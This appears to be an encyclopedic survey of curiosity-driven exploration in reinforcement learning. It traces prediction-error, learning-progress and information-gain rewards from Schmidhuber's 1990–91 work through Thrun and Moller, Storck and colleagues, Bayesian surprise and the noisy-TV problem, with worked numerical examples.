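# Curiosity-driven exploration by surprise and learning progress, from Schmidhuber and Oudeyer to language-model agents

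## Exploration, surprise and internal reward

Curiosity-driven exploration is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A curious agent learns to predict what its actions will do, and it gives itself an extra reward when its predictions are wrong, when they improve, or when it gains information. Jürgen Schmidhuber built some of the first such systems in 1990 and 1991. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan brought the idea to robotics in the 2000s, and researchers have since applied it to deep neural networks and to agents that run on language models. A difficulty throughout this work is that some events stay unpredictable however long an agent observes them, so an agent rewarded for surprise may never leave them.

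### The agent and its reward

The vocabulary comes from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook. The learner is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment moves to a new state. The transition dynamics determine the next state from the current state and action. Because the outcome may be random, the dynamics are written as a probability, P(s′ | s, a), which is the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s.

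One of the book's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go back to recharge. The reward is 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs out and the robot has to be rescued. If the robot searches when the charge is high, the charge stays high with a fixed probability and otherwise drops to low. That probability is part of the transition dynamics.

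A policy is the agent's way of acting: for every state, a probability for each available action. Learning consists of changing the policy so that the expected return, the total of future rewards, goes up. Where a task has a natural end, such as a game or a run through a maze, each run is an episode and the return can be a plain sum. For tasks without an end the usual choice is the discounted return,

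G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 39% of its face value, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 10.

### Why random action fails

Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward the outcome they want, not the method of reaching it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when this loses the game. But a reward given only for success is sparse, which makes it hard for an agent to find.

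Suppose a task has 20 steps with two possible actions at each step. Only one sequence of actions earns a reward of 1 at the end, and any wrong action ends the episode with no reward. An agent that acts at random succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576, so it needs about a million episodes on average to see its first reward. Until then, every episode returns zero, and the agent can't tell from the reward whether it failed on the first step or the last. With 30 steps, it would need more than a billion episodes on average. If each correct step gave a small reward, the agent could find the whole sequence by trying at most two actions at each step.

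The same thing happens in practice. A common exploration rule, ε-greedy, takes the best-known action most of the time and a random one otherwise. Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recall that deep networks with this rule played many Atari games at superhuman level but fell short of a novice human on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are extremely rare. In their own tests on five simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, agents that relied on the randomness of their policy had a median score of zero on every task. (One of the five, a car that must climb out of a valley, turned out to need only a random bonus.)

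The remedy is a second source of reward. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write it in the usual form:

r = r_extrinsic + β × r_intrinsic

The extrinsic reward comes from the task or environment. The agent computes the intrinsic reward from its own predictions or knowledge, and β sets the weight of this reward. The predictions come from a world model, the part of the agent that learns to predict the next state or observation from the current one and the action.

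In the 20-step task, an agent acting at random reaches the fourth step in one episode out of eight and the tenth in one out of 512. A world model that learns each step separately soon predicts the early steps well but still predicts the later ones badly. A reward for prediction error is therefore larger at later steps, which encourages the agent to go further long before it has reached the prize.

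This help has a drawback, since the reward changes while the agent is learning to maximise it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that what is new becomes old with time, and that reinforcement-learning algorithms cope badly with shifting rewards. The term "intrinsic reward" is also odd, because Sutton and Barto count the computation of reward as external to the agent even when it takes place inside the robot's body. They do so because the agent must not be able to alter the reward at will. An intrinsic reward must also be outside the agent's direct control, so the policy can influence it only by acting.

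### Surprisal

To turn "being wrong" into a number, most of the methods start from surprisal. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, trace the term to Tribus. If the world model gave probability Q(s′ | s, a) to the state that then occurred, the surprisal of that transition is

−log Q(s′ | s, a).

An outcome to which the model assigned probability 1 has a surprisal of zero. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, so an outcome with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Burda and colleagues use surprisal directly as their intrinsic reward, though their code computes something that looks simpler, the squared distance between the predicted and actual outcomes.

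The two agree under one assumption. Let the model predict a vector f(s, a) with d components, and let it treat the actual next state as Gaussian around that prediction with the same fixed variance σ² in every component. Taking minus the logarithm of the Gaussian density gives

−log Q(s′ | s, a) = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖² / 2σ² + (d/2) log(2πσ²).

When a model predicts a Gaussian with fixed variance, surprisal is the squared error multiplied by one constant plus another. This is no longer true when the model also learns its variance, as Achiam and Sastry's does. The same error then adds less to surprisal where the model predicts a higher variance, and the logarithm of the variance is no longer constant.

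### Surprise and novelty

Surprise, as used here, measures how unexpected a transition to the next state was, given the current state, the action and the world model. It therefore depends on a prediction, whereas novelty measures how rarely the agent has met a state, whatever it had predicted. Everyday language and much of the technical literature confuse the two, but *Novelty is not surprise*, a study of human exploration, includes the distinction in its model of behaviour.

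A familiar thing can be surprising when it contradicts a prediction. Barto and colleagues give the example of a driver who presses the unlock button on the key fob and then finds the car door locked.

Conversely, a new observation can be predictable. When a car's odometer turns to 100,001 kilometres, it shows a number it has never shown before, so the count of past visits is zero, but anyone who saw 100,000 could have predicted it exactly.

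Whether novelty can occur without surprise is more open to dispute. Barto and colleagues suggest that surprise may always accompany novelty, because when an agent that is constantly predicting meets something new, it will have predicted something else. Their argument does not cover the odometer, whose digits are familiar and only their combination is new. The psychologist D. E. Berlyne called this relative novelty, and used absolute novelty for a stimulus with features never experienced before. Whether novelty and surprise differ therefore depends on how the agent represents its states and how well its model generalises to states it has not seen. Random static on a television screen is extremely high in both, because practically every frame is new and no model can predict the next one.

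### What learning can remove

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s many times. The true dynamics P decide what happens, and the model Q decides how surprising it is. The average surprisal is the sum, over possible next states, of P times −log Q. Adding and subtracting log P inside the sum splits it in two:

E[−log Q] = Σ P × (−log P) + Σ P × log(P/Q)

= H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q).

H(P) is the entropy of the true dynamics, the average surprisal left for an observer who knows the dynamics perfectly. KL(P ‖ Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the truth, the extra surprisal caused by having the wrong model. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model matches the dynamics. Learning changes only Q, so it can reduce the divergence but not the entropy.

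For example, a curious agent might have two actions. One always opens a door, but the agent's untrained model gives that outcome a probability of 1/8. The other tosses a fair coin, and the model gives heads a probability of 9/10.

| Action | Entropy | Divergence before learning | Average surprisal before learning | Average surprisal after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
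| Toss the coin | 1 bit | 0.74 bits | 1.74 bits | 1 bit |

At first the door gives more reward than the coin. Once the model has learned both, the door gives none, but the coin still gives 1 bit per toss indefinitely, so an agent that maximises surprisal will end up tossing coins. Static would distract the agent far more than a coin, because a screen of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white at random, gives 10,000 bits per frame even with a perfect model.

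Achiam and Sastry wanted to reward the divergence, but computing it requires knowing P, so they dropped the entropy term and rewarded surprisal as an approximation. They concede that, with a perfect model, this reward would send the agent after the noisiest transitions. They argue that curiosity matters mostly early on, long before the model is complete, and that the agent should have found the extrinsic reward by then. This is reasonable when the noise is small compared with what remains to be learned, but it fails for the screen, which gives more intrinsic reward than the door from the first frame.

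Squared error splits in the same way. Its average is the variance of the outcome around its true mean, plus the squared distance between that mean and the prediction. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) uses a finer split from the active learning literature, into noise, bias and variance. Variance here means how much the predictions would differ if the model were trained on different limited samples. Bias is the error that arises because a model is too simple for its task, and more data may never remove it.

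### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The two parts of the identity correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty, measured here by the entropy of the true dynamics, comes from randomness in the world. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and accounts for the gap between the model and the true dynamics. More data can remove only the epistemic kind, so a curious agent should seek it out and ignore the aleatoric kind. But each transition gives the agent only one number, the surprisal, which combines both.

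An agent can try to distinguish uncertainty that more data would remove from uncertainty that would remain by keeping a set of candidate models, each with a degree of belief, instead of a single model. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) state that the expected information gain from a transition equals the entropy of the agent's overall prediction minus the average entropy of the candidates' separate predictions. If every candidate predicts that a coin is fair, the two entropies are equal and the agent expects to learn nothing from another toss. If the candidates disagree about what will happen when a door is opened, the agent expects to learn something by opening it. These quantities are all the agent's own estimates, however, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) warns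 that with limited data such estimates can be far from the uncertainty that further data would actually remove.

The boundary between noise and what can be learned also depends on the model. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a richer model that tracks more hidden variables can learn some of what a simpler one treats as noise. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) gives the example of a robot that runs fast against a wall. The bounce obeys classical mechanics, but predicting it would take complete knowledge of the robot's body and of the wall. The bounce is therefore effectively random for that robot, and a drive towards unpredictability would keep it running into the wall.

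Collecting more data does not always reduce an agent's uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two places and one hidden bit. Observations at the first place are fair coin flips unrelated to the bit, while a single observation at the second reveals it. An agent that collects data only at the first place stays exactly one bit uncertain about the second, however many observations it makes. Young uses the case to prove that the common definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more training data removes, contradicts the common way of measuring it. Unlike a passive learner, a curious agent can go to the second place and observe the bit.

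### The psychology the engineers drew on

Psychologists argued about exploration for decades before anyone programmed it, a history Kaplan and Oudeyer recount in *Intrinsically motivated machines*. Psychologists call an activity intrinsically motivated when it has no apparent reward except the activity itself, as with a child's play or an adult's crossword. In the 1950s several researchers tried to fit such behaviour into drive theory, which explained action as the reduction of a bodily deficit such as hunger. Harlow proposed a drive to manipulate, and Montgomery a drive to explore.

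Robert White criticised this approach in 1959. Hunger stops when an animal has eaten, but the tendency to explore is never satiated and does not come from a deficit in the body's tissues. White proposed that exploration can be rewarding in itself. He also wrote about a motivation for "effectance", which later authors developed into theories of competence. The intrinsic term in the combined reward is likewise independent of bodily or practical need.

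White's argument leaves open which activities are rewarding. Some theorists held that people act to reduce uncertainty, and critics replied that people often seek more of it. In 1960, Berlyne took a position between the two. He named novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity as triggers of exploration, and observed that the most rewarding situations have an intermediate level of novelty, between the familiar and the completely new. Surprisal has no such intermediate peak and keeps rising all the way to random noise, such as static.

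In Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's theory of flow, as Oudeyer and colleagues summarise it, people find reward in activities slightly beyond their current skill. The reward comes when they master a situation they previously couldn't, provided that the time and effort were neither trivial nor excessive.

These accounts were suggestive but incomplete for engineers. Oudeyer and colleagues complain that psychologists described novelty, complexity and challenge only in words, and often vaguely, so anyone building a robot first had to find something to measure. An agent programmed to seek intermediate surprise could toss a fair coin forever, because every toss gives a moderate 1 bit of surprisal. Csikszentmihalyi's description rules out the coin because it refers to a change over time, and nobody gets better at predicting a fair coin.

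## Schmidhuber rewards prediction error, then its decrease, 1990 to 1991

Schmidhuber, then at the Technical University of Munich, based his reward on a world model's prediction error, which some control systems of the time already computed. In those systems, a separate controller chose the actions, and several designs collected the model's training data by acting at random. Schmidhuber proposed using the model's errors to decide where to collect more data.

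### Reward for wrong predictions

Schmidhuber described the idea in his 1990 dissertation and then in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). The controller receives a reward whenever the world model's prediction differs from what happens, and any reasonable reinforcement-learning algorithm can train it to seek out such mismatches. The world model trains on the same events, so its predictions usually improve, the reward for repeating those events shrinks, and the controller moves on to parts of the environment that the model still predicts badly. Schmidhuber called this loss of interest boredom, and it needs no separate mechanism because the reward disappears along with the errors.

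Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, describes the system as a pair of recurrent neural networks, whose internal state carries information from one time step to the next. One network, the world model, predicted the next input and rewards from the whole history of inputs and actions. It also had an extra output unit that predicted the size of the model's own error. The unit's training target was a function of the model's current error, linear in the simplest case.

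The other network, the controller, was trained to maximize the output of the error unit. Because the world model was differentiable, the system could calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted error and adjust the controller's weights by gradient descent. The controller learned from predicted extrinsic rewards in the same way, so one training procedure served both the task and curiosity. Schmidhuber later acknowledged weaknesses in this method. Gradient descent can stop at a poor local solution, and the gradients passed through a world model that was still changing.

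A more basic weakness of the 1990 scheme was its assumption that the model would improve wherever its error was high. Schmidhuber (2006) calls this assumption optimistic in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*.

### The noise objection

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) raised an objection to his own idea of rewarding prediction error. In a non-deterministic environment, the controller will concentrate on the inherently unpredictable parts of the dynamics, where it keeps receiving reward even though its model cannot improve there. Researchers now call this the noisy-television problem.

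Schmidhuber also described a related problem that arises even without randomness. Some parts of an environment follow fixed rules that are very hard to learn, while others are easy. A controller rewarded for prediction error goes to the hard parts first, because the errors there are large and stay large. Schmidhuber wanted the system to learn the easy parts first, so it would need to estimate how hard each part was to learn.

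Schmidhuber wrote that model-building systems wasted training time exploring parts of the world they already modeled well and parts where their models were unlikely to improve. The 1990 reward prevents only the first kind of waste. To prevent the second, a system has to learn to predict how much its model is likely to improve with more training.

### Three levers

A small example shows the difference between rewarding error and rewarding its decrease. Suppose an agent can pull one of three levers. Each pull either lights a lamp (1) or leaves it dark (0). For each lever, the world model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and its error is the squared difference between that number and the result.

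Lever A never lights the lamp, and the model already predicts 0. Lever B always lights it, but the model starts by predicting 0.5. After each pull of B, the model moves its prediction halfway to 1, first to 0.75 and then to 0.875, so its squared errors on the first three pulls are 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.0156. Lever C lights the lamp at random half the time. The model already predicts 0.5, the best possible prediction, and its squared error is 0.25 whether the lamp lights or not.

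Learning progress is the error on one pull minus the error on the next pull of the same lever.

| Lever | Pull | Prediction-error reward | Learning-progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, already learned | every pull | 0 | 0 |
| B, fixed but unlearned | first | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| B | second | 0.0625 | 0.0469 |
| B | third | 0.0156 | 0.0117 |
| C, a coin | every pull | 0.25 | 0 |

With a prediction-error reward, levers B and C each give 0.25 at first. After one pull of B, the coin at C gives four times as much as B, and it keeps giving 0.25 on every pull. A hundred pulls of C give a total of 25, while B can never give more than a third in total. With a learning-progress reward, C gives nothing, so the agent does best by pulling B until the model has learned it. The total from B then approaches 0.25, the model's initial error.

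The 1990 scheme also allowed nonlinear functions of the error, but none would help, because the first pull of B gives the same error as every pull of C. To tell B from C, the agent has to compare errors over time.

### The confidence module

The 1991 system made this comparison with a second learner, the confidence module. It receives the same input as the world model, the current state and action, and learns how reliable the model's prediction is likely to be. Schmidhuber wrote that it could learn the probability that the prediction is wrong or the expected size of the error, either for the whole prediction or separately for each component. A system can estimate the probability by counting how often the model has been wrong on the same input. To estimate the expected error, it can train a network with a small learning rate to output the error the model has just made.

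Let c be the expected error according to the confidence module. After each action the module trains on the model's latest error, and the curiosity reward is the change that this training makes in its output for the same input:

Δ = c before training − c after training.

The reward is positive when the expected error goes down and negative when it goes up. The controller's curiosity goal at time t is to maximise the expected discounted sum

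E[Δₜ + γΔₜ₊₁ + γ²Δₜ₊₂ + …],

where γ is the discount rate. An action that brings no progress by itself can therefore still be worthwhile if it leads to a place where the model will improve.

Suppose the estimate c starts at 0.25 for levers B and C and moves halfway to each new error. Every error on C is 0.25, so c stays there and the reward is 0. On B, c is 0.25, 0.156 and 0.086 after the first three pulls, which gives rewards of 0, 0.094 and 0.070. Because the estimate lags behind the model, the reward comes later than in the table and is spread over more pulls, but its total still approaches 0.25.

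The agent's reward, however, comes from a change in the model's *assumed* reliability, and the starting assumption may be wrong. If c starts at 1 for the coin, it will fall towards 0.25, and the agent will collect a total reward of 0.75 from a lever it learns nothing from. If c starts at 0, the total is −0.25. Schmidhuber initialised the module at random, so either could happen. With a separate estimate for each lever, the undiscounted rewards from a lever add up to the first estimate minus the last, so the coin can't give an unlimited amount.

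### The learning loop

To turn this reward into behaviour, Schmidhuber used Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins had published in 1989. It keeps a value Q(x, a) for taking action a in state x, which estimates the discounted return that will follow. A second function, U(x), holds the value of the best action in state x. The modules start with random settings, and at each time step the system does the following:

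1. With a set probability it takes the action that the controller proposes. Otherwise it takes a random one.
2. The world model predicts the next state, and the agent acts and observes what happens. The model trains on the outcome, and the confidence module trains on the model's error. The reward r is the extrinsic reward, if there is any, plus Δ.
3. The system updates the value of the action it took, Q(x, a) ← (1 − β)Q(x, a) + β(r + γU(x′)), where x′ is the new state and β the learning rate. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts the old value twice, apparently by mistake. This is the usual form.)
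4. The controller trains to propose the action with the highest Q in state x.
5. U(x) takes the value of that action.

In step 3, when the agent makes progress in one state, the value of the action that led there rises, then the value of the action before that, until the agent has learned a route to that state. By then the model may have nothing left to learn there. Schmidhuber says this caused no trouble in the toy world of 1991 because the agent kept updating its values from recent experience, but he concedes that he chose the learning rate by rule of thumb.

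An agent can learn to seek a reward that disappears wherever the agent has already collected it. Schmidhuber gives an example with red and blue boxes. Every red box holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box produces white noise. The agent need only learn to open the next unopened red box, which works if it can generalise from the boxes it has opened to those it hasn't. An agent that stored a separate value for each box would have no basis for predicting a reward from a new red one.

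### Predicting changes in the model directly

The 1991 paper also describes a variant without a confidence module. A network called H receives the model's input and learns to predict how much the model's output will change when the model trains on the outcome. The reward is the absolute value of the predicted change.

This works because H learns the average change in the model's prediction. Suppose the model keeps moving its prediction for the coin halfway to each result. From 0.5, the prediction rises by 0.25 if the lamp lights and falls by 0.25 if it doesn't. Over many pulls the rises and falls cancel, so H learns to predict a change of about zero. For lever B, every change goes in the same direction, so H predicts a clear change until the model has learned the lever. The system must average the changes before ignoring their signs. If it ignored the signs first, the coin would keep producing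 a reward forever.

Schmidhuber later wrote that H approximates the rate at which the model's error changes. Strictly, H predicts changes in the model's output, which can change without becoming more accurate, for example when a network forgets something it had learned. The confidence module is closer to measuring learning progress in this respect because it trains on errors.

### Which data should measure progress?

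Comparing a model's error before and after learning can also mislead if the comparison uses only the pull the model just learned from. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for the coin, the lamp lights, and the prediction moves to 0.75. The error on that pull falls from 0.25 to 0.0625, an apparent progress of 0.1875, the same as lever B gave on its first pull. But over a long record with equal numbers of lit and dark results, the average error rises from 0.25 to 0.3125. A reward based on that one pull would therefore go to a model that has become worse at predicting the coin.

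Schmidhuber therefore recommends testing the old and new models on the agent's entire history. Each test takes more computation as the history grows, and he admits that no implementation up to 2006 had used such a well-founded measure. The 1991 system measured only the recent effects of learning. Its confidence module avoids the trap with the coin because it trains on the error of the prediction made before the outcome was known, and it averages over many pulls. Even so, Oudeyer and Kaplan later claimed that their own measure of progress was more robust.

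An agent rewarded for reducing its prediction error can still spend much of its time on noise, as a modern toy program shows. In cybertronai's *curiosity-three-regions*, an informal reconstruction that departs from the 1991 design in several ways, the agent chooses among a region with 4 fixed values to learn, a region of pure noise and a region with 128 fixed values to learn. The reward is the drop in average error from one window of 50 errors to the next, and a rise counts as zero. After 5,000 steps of one run, the agent had spent 43% of its time in the region with 128 values, 33% in the noise and 24% in the region with 4 values. The regions ranked in the same order in all ten runs.

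The agent preferred the region with the most to learn, as intended, but it also preferred noise to a region it had mastered. The average error on noise rises and falls by chance, and because the program counts only the drops, noise produces a small, steady reward. The 1991 reward also counts the rises, as negative reward, so they offset the drops.

### An experiment with 100 states

Reiner Wahnsiedler ran the experiments for *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*. The agent moved around a two-dimensional world with 100 states. The world model had to predict how this world would react to the agent, and the reactions were partly deterministic and partly random. The world model, the confidence module, the controller and the Q function were each a neural network trained by backpropagation.

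A second agent explored the same world by random search. To compare the two, Schmidhuber added up the squared differences between the model's predictions and the correct values for the deterministic reactions only. This error fell up to 10 times faster with curiosity than with random search. He explains that the curious agent soon found the states where its model could still improve and concentrated on them, while random search wasted much of its time on the others.

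The score suits the question because no model can predict random reactions well. But the factor of ten probably depends heavily on the proportion of states that were learnable. If only 10 of the 100 states had been learnable, an agent visiting all 100 equally would have spent a tenth of its time usefully, and an agent visiting only those 10 would have learned about ten times faster. The paper does not give this proportion, the number of runs or the spread of results, and "up to" describes the best case.

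Schmidhuber tested the new reward against random search, but he also left out the most important comparison, with the 1990 reward for prediction error in the same world. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can estimate its own learning progress well enough to explore a small noisy world efficiently, but not how much of the advantage came from replacing error with progress. The lever example does give good reason to expect that the 1990 reward would have done badly.

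The test also did not show that the method would work on a larger scale. Schmidhuber expected the benefits to grow with the complexity of the environment, but he left more complex worlds, and networks with hidden units that might generalise between states, to further experiments. The method was also limited by standard Q-learning, which assumes that the current input contains everything the agent needs to choose well. The recurrent controller of 1990 could in principle remember earlier inputs, but Schmidhuber reports that by 2010 nobody had combined it with the 1991 reward. His group's next step, in 1995, was to replace squared error with information gain.

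### Sutton's Dyna and the competence map

Other researchers were also looking for something better than random exploration. Richard Sutton's Dyna systems, published in 1990, used a learned world model to reduce the number of real trials an agent needed to solve a task. To keep the model up to date, Sutton added an exploration bonus for actions the agent had not tried recently. The bonus depended on elapsed time, not prediction error.

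An agent with only this bonus to follow would keep returning to all three levers. It would not be especially attracted to the coin, but it would spend about two thirds of its pulls on levers A and C, from which its model has nothing to learn. It would have an advantage if somebody rewired lever A, because an agent driven by learning progress has no reason to return to a lever it has mastered and would discover the change only through an occasional random action.

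Thrun and Moller combined prediction error with elapsed time in *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*. Their competence map is a network that learns to predict the world model's error, much like Schmidhuber's confidence module, and the agent prefers actions with high predicted error. After each step, the map trains on the error the model just made, then on five random state-action pairs as if the model had made the largest possible error on each. Real errors correct these inflated estimates in places the agent keeps visiting, but elsewhere the predicted error slowly rises until the agent returns.

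The agent had to explore and also reach a goal, and these aims can conflict. A robot drawn equally towards the goal and an unexplored corner may stay where it is. Thrun and Moller therefore gave the agent a variable weight between the two aims, and an update rule that pushes the weight close to one extreme or the other. The agent explores for a while and then switches to the goal, for instance when it predicts a collision.

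They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to cross a room without touching the walls or an obstacle. There were two equally good paths. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions, with the model's final error as a percentage of its initial error.

| Method | Attempts | Crashes | Paths found | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | 10,000 | 9,993 | 0 | 2.5% |
| Heading for the goal only | 15,000 | 11,000 | 1 | 0.7% |
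| Competence map with switching | 15,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 0.4% |

Random exploration had a third fewer attempts, but it reached the goal in only 7 of its 10,000, so more attempts would have made little difference. The robot that headed only for the goal learned a model that was accurate only along one path. The competence map did better on every measure. The low number of crashes is not due to curiosity alone, because the switching rule also steered the robot away from predicted collisions.

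The noise objection also applies to this method, because the agent goes where it predicts a large error and, as Thrun and Moller put it, *assumes* that it will learn most there. The predicted error for a coin toss would stay high however often the robot tossed the coin. Thrun and Moller noted a different limit, which is that the agent tries to explore more or less the whole space of states and actions. This is impossible in many larger problems.

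### The dispute over adversarial networks

The 1990 scheme later became part of a dispute about priority. In a generative adversarial network, introduced in 2014, a generator produces artificial examples such as images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Schmidhuber (2019) argues that this is a special case of his 1990 curiosity, in which the controller maximises the same error that the world model minimises. In his account, the generator is the controller, and the discriminator is a world model that predicts only whether an image belongs to a given set (1) or not (0). The 2014 paper, *Generative Adversarial Nets*, instead named another of Schmidhuber's methods, predictability minimization, as the most relevant earlier work on competing networks. Its first author, Ian Goodfellow, replied in 2017 that he saw no significant connection between that method and his own. His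 reply came before the 2019 paper and does not address the argument about curiosity. Schmidhuber's claim is fair to the extent that both schemes have two networks competing over a single error. But a discriminator also trains on real examples that the generator did not make, whereas the 1990 world model learned from the results of the controller's own actions. The aims also differ, because a generator is trained to reach the point where the discriminator can do no better than chance, and at that point a curious agent would have nothing left to learn.

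## Information gain and compression progress, 1995 to 2013

The 1991 system rewarded a fall in the world model's expected error. But in a random environment, a model can only learn how likely each outcome is. *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments* (Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1995) therefore rewarded an agent for changes in its estimated probabilities. Schmidhuber later developed a more general reward, compression progress, and argued that it also explains why people enjoy music, jokes and physics.

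### Information gain from counts

The agent keeps a table of counts. For each state s and action a, it records how often it has tried the action there and how often each next state followed. Its estimate of a transition probability is the second number divided by the first. After every action the agent updates its estimates and compares them with the old ones. One of the rewards in the paper is the KL divergence of the new estimates from the old:

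r = Σ P_new(s′ | s, a) × log [P_new(s′ | s, a) / P_old(s′ | s, a)],

where the sum covers all possible next states. Q-learning then finds the actions that bring the most reward, as in 1991. There is no extrinsic reward, because the agent's only task is to build a model.

Suppose such an agent tosses a fair coin. It starts with one pseudo-count, an imaginary observation, for each side, so its estimate for heads is 1/2. The first toss gives heads, the counts become 2 and 1, and the estimate moves to 2/3. The reward is

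2/3 × log₂(4/3) + 1/3 × log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.08 bits.

If the counts start at 1 each, 100 evenly split tosses bring them to 51 and 51. Another head moves the estimated probability of heads only from 0.5 to 52/103, about 0.505, and the reward is about 0.00007 bits. An agent rewarded for surprisal would keep tossing, but one rewarded for information gain would soon get more reward from doing something else.

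Storck and colleagues used real counts without pseudo-counts, so if the first toss gives heads, the estimate for tails is zero and the first tail makes the divergence infinite. They avoided this by leaving out any outcome whose old or new estimate is zero. But under that rule, a tail on the second toss earns −0.5 bits, so the agent loses reward for discovering that the coin can land tails. They also proposed two simpler rewards: the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, and the absolute change in the entropy of the estimate. These two worked best in the experiments.

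After n trials, the absolute changes in probability shrink in proportion to 1/n, but the KL divergence shrinks faster, as 1/n². Over an endless series of coin tosses, the absolute changes therefore add up to an unlimited total, though it grows very slowly, while the KL rewards add up to a finite one. The faster rate contradicts the assumption that all three rewards shrink as 1/n, which was the reason given for expecting the choice among them to matter little.

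### A world with one random state

The first test world had 10 states and 10 actions. In states 1 to 9, nine of the actions left the agent where it was and the tenth moved it to the next state. In state 10, every action sent it to one of the ten states at random. An agent can learn everything about the first nine states by trying each action once in each state. State 10 takes many more visits, because the agent has to estimate ten probabilities for each of ten actions. An agent that explores well therefore seeks out state 10 and keeps returning until its estimates are accurate.

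The table shows how far the estimated probabilities were from the true ones, as a sum of KL divergences over all states and actions.

| Actions taken | Random search | Reward for change in probabilities | Reward for change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.97 | 65.49 | 67.73 |
| 8,192 | 3.72 | 3.88 | 4.08 |
| 32,768 | 3.43 | 1.44 | 1.27 |
| 262,144 | 1.07 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The curious agents did far worse than random search at first, because Q-learning takes time to locate the reward. They overtook it only after more than 8,000 actions.

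A second world had the same layout but with 100 states and 100 actions. Storck and colleagues measured progress by the total entropy of the estimated probabilities, which approaches 460.5 as the model becomes correct. Random search needed 1.6 billion actions to reach 459, and the curious agent needed 26 million, about 60 times fewer. To reach only 170, random search needed 3.0 million actions and the curious agent needed 1.1 million.

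Most of this advantage comes from the layout. An agent acting at random takes 100 tries on average to leave each state, so it visits the random state about once in 4,951 steps. An agent that always moves on gets there about once in 50 steps. Curiosity would help much less in a world where random actions easily reached the informative states. The paper compares its method only with random search and names Kaelbling's interval estimation algorithm as a better competitor for future tests.

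### Bayesian surprise

In 2005, Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi used the term "Bayesian surprise" for the divergence between an observer's beliefs before and after an observation, and used this measure to predict where people look. Schmidhuber wrote in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) that it explained certain patterns of visual attention better than some earlier approaches. In his 2010 overview, he added that Itti and Baldi's website describes their approach as formally identical to the 1995 one.

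Storck and colleagues used the formula to compare two estimates of the next state. Bayesian surprise usually uses the same formula to compare degrees of belief in whole models, such as every possible bias of a coin. If an agent starts with equal belief in every bias, the first toss gives 0.28 bits of Bayesian surprise, but 0.08 bits if the agent compares just its estimates of the next toss. After 100 evenly split tosses, another toss gives about 0.007 bits of Bayesian surprise, a hundred times the reward from comparing estimates, because the agent can become more certain about the bias even when its best guess hardly changes. VIME, a deep-learning method from 2016, applied Bayesian surprise to the weights of a neural network.

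Both versions give smaller and smaller rewards for coin tosses, so the noise does not trap the agent as long as other places offer larger rewards. This requires the agent's models to include the right kind of randomness. If they all assumed that a coin lands the same way every time, the agent would have no correct model to settle on.

### Modules that bet against each other

Counting can also miss real regularities. Schmidhuber gives the example of the digits of π, which look random to any simple statistical learner that predicts each digit from the few before it, although a very short program computes all of them. To find such a regularity, a system has to search through programs.

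Between 1997 and 2002, Schmidhuber built a system that could generate abstract questions with yes-or-no answers. One such question is whether storage cell 15 will contain the value 5 after a certain program has run until it executes a special interrupt. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time* (2022) contrasts this system with his 1990 system, whose questions always concerned every detail of future inputs, such as pixels.

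The system had two modules, which Schmidhuber called the left brain and the right brain. Each could write programs that modified themselves. A round went as follows:

1. One module suggests an experiment, in the form of a program to run, and predicts the result.
2. The other module either declines or accepts the bet by predicting the opposite.
3. If it accepts, the system runs the program and checks. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser −1.
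4. The loser learns from the result, for instance when the system copies the winner over it, so the two no longer disagree about that question.

Suppose one module gives "yes" a probability of 90% and the other gives it 10%. Each has expected winnings of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so both accept the bet. If both give "yes" 90%, neither will bet on "no". If the result is a coin toss and both give "yes" 50%, their expected winnings are zero, and running the program still takes time that they could spend on profitable bets. The modules therefore bet on questions where they are confident of different answers, so at least one of them is wrong and can learn from the result.

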